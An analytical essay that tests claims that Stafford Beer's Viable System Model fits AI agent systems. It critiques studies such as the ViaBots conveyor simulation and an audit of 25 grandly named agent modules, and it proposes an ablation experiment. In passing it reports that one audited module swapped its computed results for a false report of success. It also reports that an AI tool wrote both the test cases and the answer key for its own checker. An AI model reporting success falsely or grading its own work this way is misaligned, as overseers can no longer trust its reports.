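Truszkowski and Karlin, in *A Cybernetic Approach to the Modeling of Agent Communities*, applied Beer's model around 2000 to groups of software agents that would run spacecraft for NASA. Each agent looks after one subsystem, such as power or temperature. A simple governor makes routine corrections, and the agent replans only when the governor shows that the subsystem may be leaving its healthy range. A central auditor, which is a good example of Beer's audit channel, checks for problems that ordinary performance figures would miss, such as an instrument that works normally but draws more current than usual. But Truszkowski and Karlin called their paper expository, a first attempt to describe agents in Beer's terms rather than measure them.

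In 2001 IBM called for computer systems that manage themselves, much as the nervous system controls the heartbeat without conscious thought. *Towards a Systemic Approach to Autonomic Systems Engineering* (Bustard, Sterritt and colleagues, 2005) suggested checking designs for such systems against Beer's model. Its example was an ordinary operating system, in which the virus checker was the audit function and automatic updates were part of System 4. The researchers planned experiments but had not run any.

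Thompson (2011), in *Viable Computing Systems*, translated the model into set theory. She applied it to a program that switches between sorting methods depending on how disordered its data are, and reported a "surprisingly good fit". She assigned the sorting method to System 2, which keeps units from disrupting each other, but it is hard to see which units a sorting method coordinates. She left an implementable version to future work.

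The agents Strix and Lumen, which Kellogg described in January 2026, do at least run. He reports that agents of this kind can work for days on hard problems, and he thinks they improve on ChatGPT about as much as ChatGPT improved on what came before. The closest he comes to a before-and-after comparison is with Lumen, a coding agent that was busy from the start but, he says, could work autonomously only after he gave it a set of values, which he counts as System 5. He gives no figures. His recipe for developing System 5 also includes doing real work with the agent and giving it plenty of feedback, which might have improved Lumen even without the System 5 label.

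### A conveyor belt with and without management

Ardavs and colleagues at Riga Technical University took measurements of their design, ViaBots, by simulating 15 robots beside a conveyor belt (*Long-Term Adaptivity in Distributed Intelligent Systems*, 2019). The belt carries three types of part, in a mix that changes over four "seasons". Each robot handles two of the types quickly and the other at a third of the speed, and changing its tools takes about as long as processing three parts. The belt stops if a part reaches the end and no robot can take it.

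Each type of part has its own System 2. System 3 compares the speed each type needs with the speed available, and a System 2 with a shortage asks to borrow a robot from the others. Another System 2 gives one up only if it would still be better off than the one asking. System 4 forecasts the mix of parts, and a human user acts as System 5.

Ardavs and colleagues then switched functions off. Performance fell by 14% without fresh forecasts from System 4 and by 40% without fresh targets from System 3. With no management at all, the belt stood idle for 90% longer than under the full design. They concluded that these results proved the value of each function.

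The functions clearly affected the result, which is more than anyone has shown for the other designs. But the percentages are hard to interpret:

- System 4 did not have to forecast anything, because it read the same figures that the simulator used to generate the parts. When the researchers switched it off, System 3 went on giving its last forecast a weight of 70%. The 14% is therefore the difference between perfect forecasts and stale ones. A line that had never had a System 4 would have gone by the parts on the belt, and might have done better than one with stale forecasts.
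- Freezing System 3's targets also stopped every transfer of robots, so the 40% measures the loss of coordination and forecasting as well as of internal control.
- In the run without management, the researchers assigned robots to parts without regard to ability. Such a robot works at (9 + 9 + 3)/3 = 7% of a part per time step on average, while one doing a job that suits it manages 9%. Anyone who looked at the robots' specifications could have avoided that loss.

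The study also measured success only by idle time, so it could not show whether each function prevents its own kind of failure. Nor did it compare the system with an alternative. An ordinary scheduling program with the same robots and the same perfect forecasts might have kept the belt moving just as well.

In *A Design of the ViaBots Model for Industrial Assembly Line* (2020), Pudane, Ardavs and colleagues moved the design to real robots. Mechanical arms put cones into holes in boxes, with a humanoid robot called Pepper in reserve. The team had not yet tested the line and planned to compare it with one that has a fixed configuration. That comparison would show whether adapting helps when the work changes, but the same test would apply to any adaptive design, including those not based on Beer's work.

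### Which part is which system?

If Beer's functions are real features of these systems, different people should find them in the same places. In Substrate's *OrgLens* (2026), Doug Belshaw, who uses systems methods to diagnose organisations, assigns the parts of an agent program called Raven to Beer's functions. He thinks Raven resembles Beer's model because anyone who builds a system of autonomous parts has to solve the problems the model addresses. The table compares his assignments with others.

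| What the part does | Where designers put it |
|---|---|
| Puts jobs in order | System 2 (Belshaw); System 3 (Kellogg) |
| Moves workers between jobs or groups | System 2, using targets from System 3 (Ardavs and colleagues); System 3 (Truszkowski and Karlin) |
| Watches what agents do and corrects or stops them | System 2 (Truszkowski and Karlin); System 3 (Belshaw); System 5 (Kellogg) |
| Looks for changes outside | System 4 (all four) |
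| Sets purpose or policy | System 5 (all four) |

Designers mostly agree on Systems 4 and 5 but often disagree on the functions between Systems 1 and 4. Kellogg classes the job queue of his own agent, Lumen, as System 2 but adds that it "can also be viewed as System 3". Beer's engineers in Chile had similar trouble classifying quality control.

The disagreement matters because the labels determine what the model predicts. Suppose a designer switches off the program that watches the agents. If it was System 2, the agents should start undoing each other's work. If it was System 5, the fleet should swing between present and future work or neglect one of them. Whichever failure followed, one of the designers in the table could say that Beer's model had predicted it.

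Writers on agents also differ about the model's shape. Truszkowski and Karlin treat the five systems as five levels of recursion. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* presents them as a hierarchy. *VSM*, a page of notes that Strix generated for Kellogg's website, says they are not a hierarchy. It also rejects a proposed System 6, on the grounds that any such function belongs to Systems 3 and 4 of some larger system. Because the model is recursive, the same answer could be given for any function it seems to lack. algoplexity's *Cybernetic Intelligence* says the model "maps cleanly" onto four kinds of part, although the model has five functions.

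Finding out how bad the problem is would take little work. Suppose two designers separately assign the same 20 parts to Beer's functions and agree on 12, when they would have agreed on about five by guessing. Their agreement beyond chance is (12 − 5)/(20 − 5), or 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With agreement that low, the results of a test of the fleet would depend partly on who had labelled its parts.

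### Borrowed authority

Cybernetics had a reputation for this kind of flexibility long before anyone built AI agents. In *How to Be Universal*, Bowker (1993) studied how its practitioners argued, between 1943 and 1970, that they had founded a universal science. One habit he described is "legitimacy exchange", in which a researcher with a bold claim cites support from another field, while people in that field cite him to support their own claims. For example, an engineer might defend talk of machines with purposes by citing a physiologist, who defends talk of the brain as a machine by citing the engineer. Both claims then look better supported, though neither person has done a new experiment.

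Citing another field is reasonable when that field has done the work, but writers on management and on technical systems can each assume that the other has. Ardavs and colleagues justify using Beer's model for robots partly by its record in human organisations, and call Chile arguably its "most massive validation", although Chile barely tried the division of authority that was meant to protect its factories. Pudane and colleagues then cite the conveyor simulation as proof that the model is useful in technical systems. Admirers such as David Teece, in turn, point to AI as a reason for Beer's revival. A reader who follows these citations will find confident claims but very few measurements to support them.

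The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of a related mistake in a 1976 article, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained that programmers name parts of their programs after what they hope the parts will do. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and may fool himself as well as his readers. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood.

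His remedy works well on agents. Kellogg and Strix developed "synthetic dopamine", a file in which the agent records its successes. The harness puts the last seven days of entries into the agent's context. If Kellogg renamed the file "recent successes", the agent would work as before. Neuroscientists associate dopamine with the gap between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and a list of successes contains no expectations. The list may still be useful, and Kellogg says only that it may reinforce good behaviour. But it would have to help by reminding the agent of what went well. That explanation is simpler and easier to test, because Kellogg could leave the list out in alternate weeks.

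### Twenty-five named modules

In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an open-source agent system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names such as theory of mind, causal reasoning and global workspace (a psychological theory in which the contents of the mind compete to be broadcast to the rest of it). For each module, they asked what it computes, whether that is a real algorithm, whether the result reaches any output, and what side effects it has.

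None of the 25 modules affected what the program did next. In 18 of them, the computed value never reached an output. Four others added only decorative text or unused data. Two did calculations that the program threw away or replaced with a false report of success. The last made a real call to a language model but ignored seven results that it had computed first.

The "seven emotions" module contains twelve emotions, and the self-awareness module picks its level of uncertainty at random. The researchers fed 200 different sets of contents to the global workspace and got the same consciousness score, 0.3867, every time. The workspace ran whenever the program called it, so it would have appeared to work in a log. The method meant to broadcast between the two "hemispheres" also ran but did nothing.

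Before running experiments on 11 of the modules and on part of a second system, Chen and colleagues wrote down 61 criteria, of which 53 held and five failed. They also repaired two modules. One, a planner named after the principle of least action in physics, solved one of 36 test problems at first and all 36 after they fixed five programming faults. The quantity called "action" played no part in the planner's search before the repair, and they left that unchanged, so the planner's success doesn't come from the principle it is named after.

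The audit is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Chen and colleagues chose one repository and do not claim that it is typical. Language models did the first round of checking, and nobody measured how consistent their judgments were. The second system did better. Its calculation was real, but a single missing entry disconnected it from the test of whether the result was meaningful.

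The method works for software built on Beer's model, with one addition. A designer should ask whether the component called System 4 runs, whether changing its output changes what the fleet does, and whether that change is the one Beer's theory predicts. ViaBots passes the first two checks. The third is needed because a component can be indispensable for reasons unrelated to its name, as the planner shows.

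### Other theories fit too

People have also found theories of organisation other than Beer's in agent systems. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) uses the work of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every viable social system must do four things: obtain resources, pursue goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Each function divides into the same four, which gives 16 cells, and Ruan divides those once more to get 64. Like Beer's followers, Ruan calls the scheme recursive and cybernetic, and explains it with a thermostat.

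Ruan applied the 64 functions to OpenClaw, a network of agents that people run independently and connect over the internet, and found evidence for 19% of them. Ruan concludes that OpenClaw is not yet a social system in the full sense, much as Beer could call a struggling organisation barely viable. But OpenClaw had more than two million monthly users at the time, so one could also conclude that a system can do quite well without most of what Parsons considered essential. Ruan also attributes a breach that exposed 1.5 million agents' access tokens to missing institutions, whereas a security engineer would more likely blame whoever failed to protect the tokens.

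Biology also fits, because IBM and Beer both started from the nervous system. Ardavs and colleagues describe a NASA plan for swarms of small spacecraft that configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves. Pudane and colleagues point out that Beer's functions, apart from recursion, resemble IBM's standard control loop, in which a program monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a response and carries it out.

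Much of the practical advice is also available without any theory of organisms or societies. Kellogg's System 2 consists of version control, a queue and a lock that stops two processes from changing the same memory at once, all of which programmers have used for decades. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has a standard way to pass problems upwards. A supervisor program restarts any worker that crashes. After too many restarts within a set period, it shuts down its workers and itself, and the supervisor above takes over. This closely resembles the timed warnings planned for Chile's factories, repeated at every level, and it has run in telephone networks.

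Multi-agent researchers had their own method for assigning jobs by 1980, when Reid Smith published the contract net. An agent announces a job, other agents bid, and the announcer picks the best bid. Ardavs and colleagues mention it as a standard method for assigning a single job. With some changes, it could probably have allocated the robots on their conveyor belt, and it would have been a much better baseline than no management at all.

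A builder therefore learns little from a design's success when all these theories recommend it, and more from cases where they disagree. In 1974 the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith argued that uncertain work requires people to exchange more information while they do it. An organisation can cope by improving its central information systems or by letting units deal with each other directly. Or it can reduce the need to communicate, either by allowing slack (extra time and spare resources) or by giving each unit everything it needs for a whole job. Galbraith treated these as alternatives, so in his account an organisation with enough slack can manage with less coordination. Beer claimed that all five of his functions are necessary, so no amount of slack should make up for a missing one.

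### What a checklist is good for

A list of functions can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. Kellogg observed that nearly all discussion of agents in 2025 was about System 1, with a little about Systems 2 and 3. Someone who learns that the list has five systems will at least ask who is watching the outside world. Fletcher and Khan similarly defend the model as a diagnosis of what must be present in some form, rather than a plan for five departments.

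Bustard and colleagues made perhaps the most sensible case, that engineers should design their software as usual and then check it against Beer's functions for anything missing. The list takes little effort to learn, whereas Checkland's soft systems methodology, which they also considered, can take months to apply. In their example, checking the policy function revealed a small but real fault. An operating system reports low toner to whoever is printing instead of the technician who looks after the printer, because it has no information about the workplace.

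Belshaw automated a similar check for human organisations. An AI agent turns interview notes into a structured description, and ordinary code then looks for gaps, such as an outlook function that nobody is responsible for. In a first test on two fictional organisations, the code found all 18 planted problems and raised no false alarms about the healthy parts. This shows that the code works when given a good description. But the AI tool that wrote the code had also invented the organisations and the answer key, and a second test exposed three gaps in the checks. The agent also made errors in its descriptions, such as choosing the wrong level of recursion, a mistake people make too.

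To test whether Beer's list works better than an ordinary design-review list of the same length, a company could take 30 designs for agent systems and remove something important from each. Some reviewers would use Beer's list, some the ordinary list, and some no list. The company would count the omissions each group found and the groundless complaints it made. If the two lists did equally well, engineers could use whichever they found easier to remember.

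### An experiment that would decide

The checklist trial would not show whether Beer's functions are the right way to divide up a fleet. Testing that requires removing the functions from a fleet one at a time, and engineers already run similar experiments. *YouRA* (2026) removed four components in turn from an autonomous research system, including a separate high-level controller. Every removal significantly lowered the overall score across 30 matched combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that each component helps. Because all four removals lowered the same score, it isn't evidence that the components do different jobs.

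A test of Beer's model could use copies of the 20-agent fleet that maintains an online shop. Some copies would be complete, and six other groups of copies would each lack a different function: coordination, internal control, audit, the alarm, outlook or policy. Before the test, designers who had not built the fleet would say which component performs which function, and the experimenters would redesign any component the designers disagreed about.

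Every fleet in the test must have the same amount of computing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that replacing several agents with one while also cutting the number of calls to the model changes two things at once. If a fleet lacks a function, the computing that function would have used should therefore go to the agents that do the work. This makes the test fairer and harder for Beer's ideas to pass, because a designer who leaves out an audit can use that computing for something else.

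The experiment also needs events that each function is meant to handle, because an outlook function is useless in a month when nothing changes outside. The experimenters would plant the same events in every fleet, at the same times and without warning: two components that need incompatible formats, a joint release that depends on three agents, a false test report, card numbers in a log, an outside service that will close after a month's notice, and a dispute over whether to repair old software or build new. To detect a rise in failures from 10% to 20% with reasonable confidence, they would need about 200 events of each kind per group, and more if failures in the same fleet tend to occur together.

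*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) recommends declaring in advance what result would count against a control, and including the extra work that the control causes. Here, the experimenters could measure all six of the failures that Beer's account predicts, one for each missing function, in every fleet. They would scale each failure by how much it varies among complete fleets, and note which rose most when each function was removed. They could declare in advance that at least four of the six predictions must be right. If the type of failure had nothing to do with the missing function, each prediction would be right about one time in six, and the chance of getting four or more right would be under 1%.

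Passing that test would still not be enough, because any engineer would make most of Beer's predictions. Engineers who have never read Beer should make their own predictions from a plain description of each component, with the numbered names removed. Beer's correct predictions would count in his favour only if these engineers missed them.

Another group of fleets would follow Galbraith. Each unit would have all the skills and tools for its part of the shop, deadlines would be looser, and there would be no separate coordination function. The agents, events and total computing would stay the same. The experimenters would also try looser deadlines in the fleets built to Beer's model, both with and without coordination. Suppose agents in Beer's fleets undo 10% of each other's edits with coordination and 30% without it. If looser deadlines cut the 30% to 12% because the agents could take turns,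 the extra time would have replaced most of a function that Beer considered necessary.

If Beer's fleets passed the test of predictions and also produced more working software than Galbraith's, builders would have a good reason to learn the five systems. If Beer's fleets passed but the two designs did equally well, the functions would be real, but builders could choose the cheaper design. If fleets without an outlook or policy function did as well as complete ones over several months of planted changes, builders of such fleets could drop those functions and their names.
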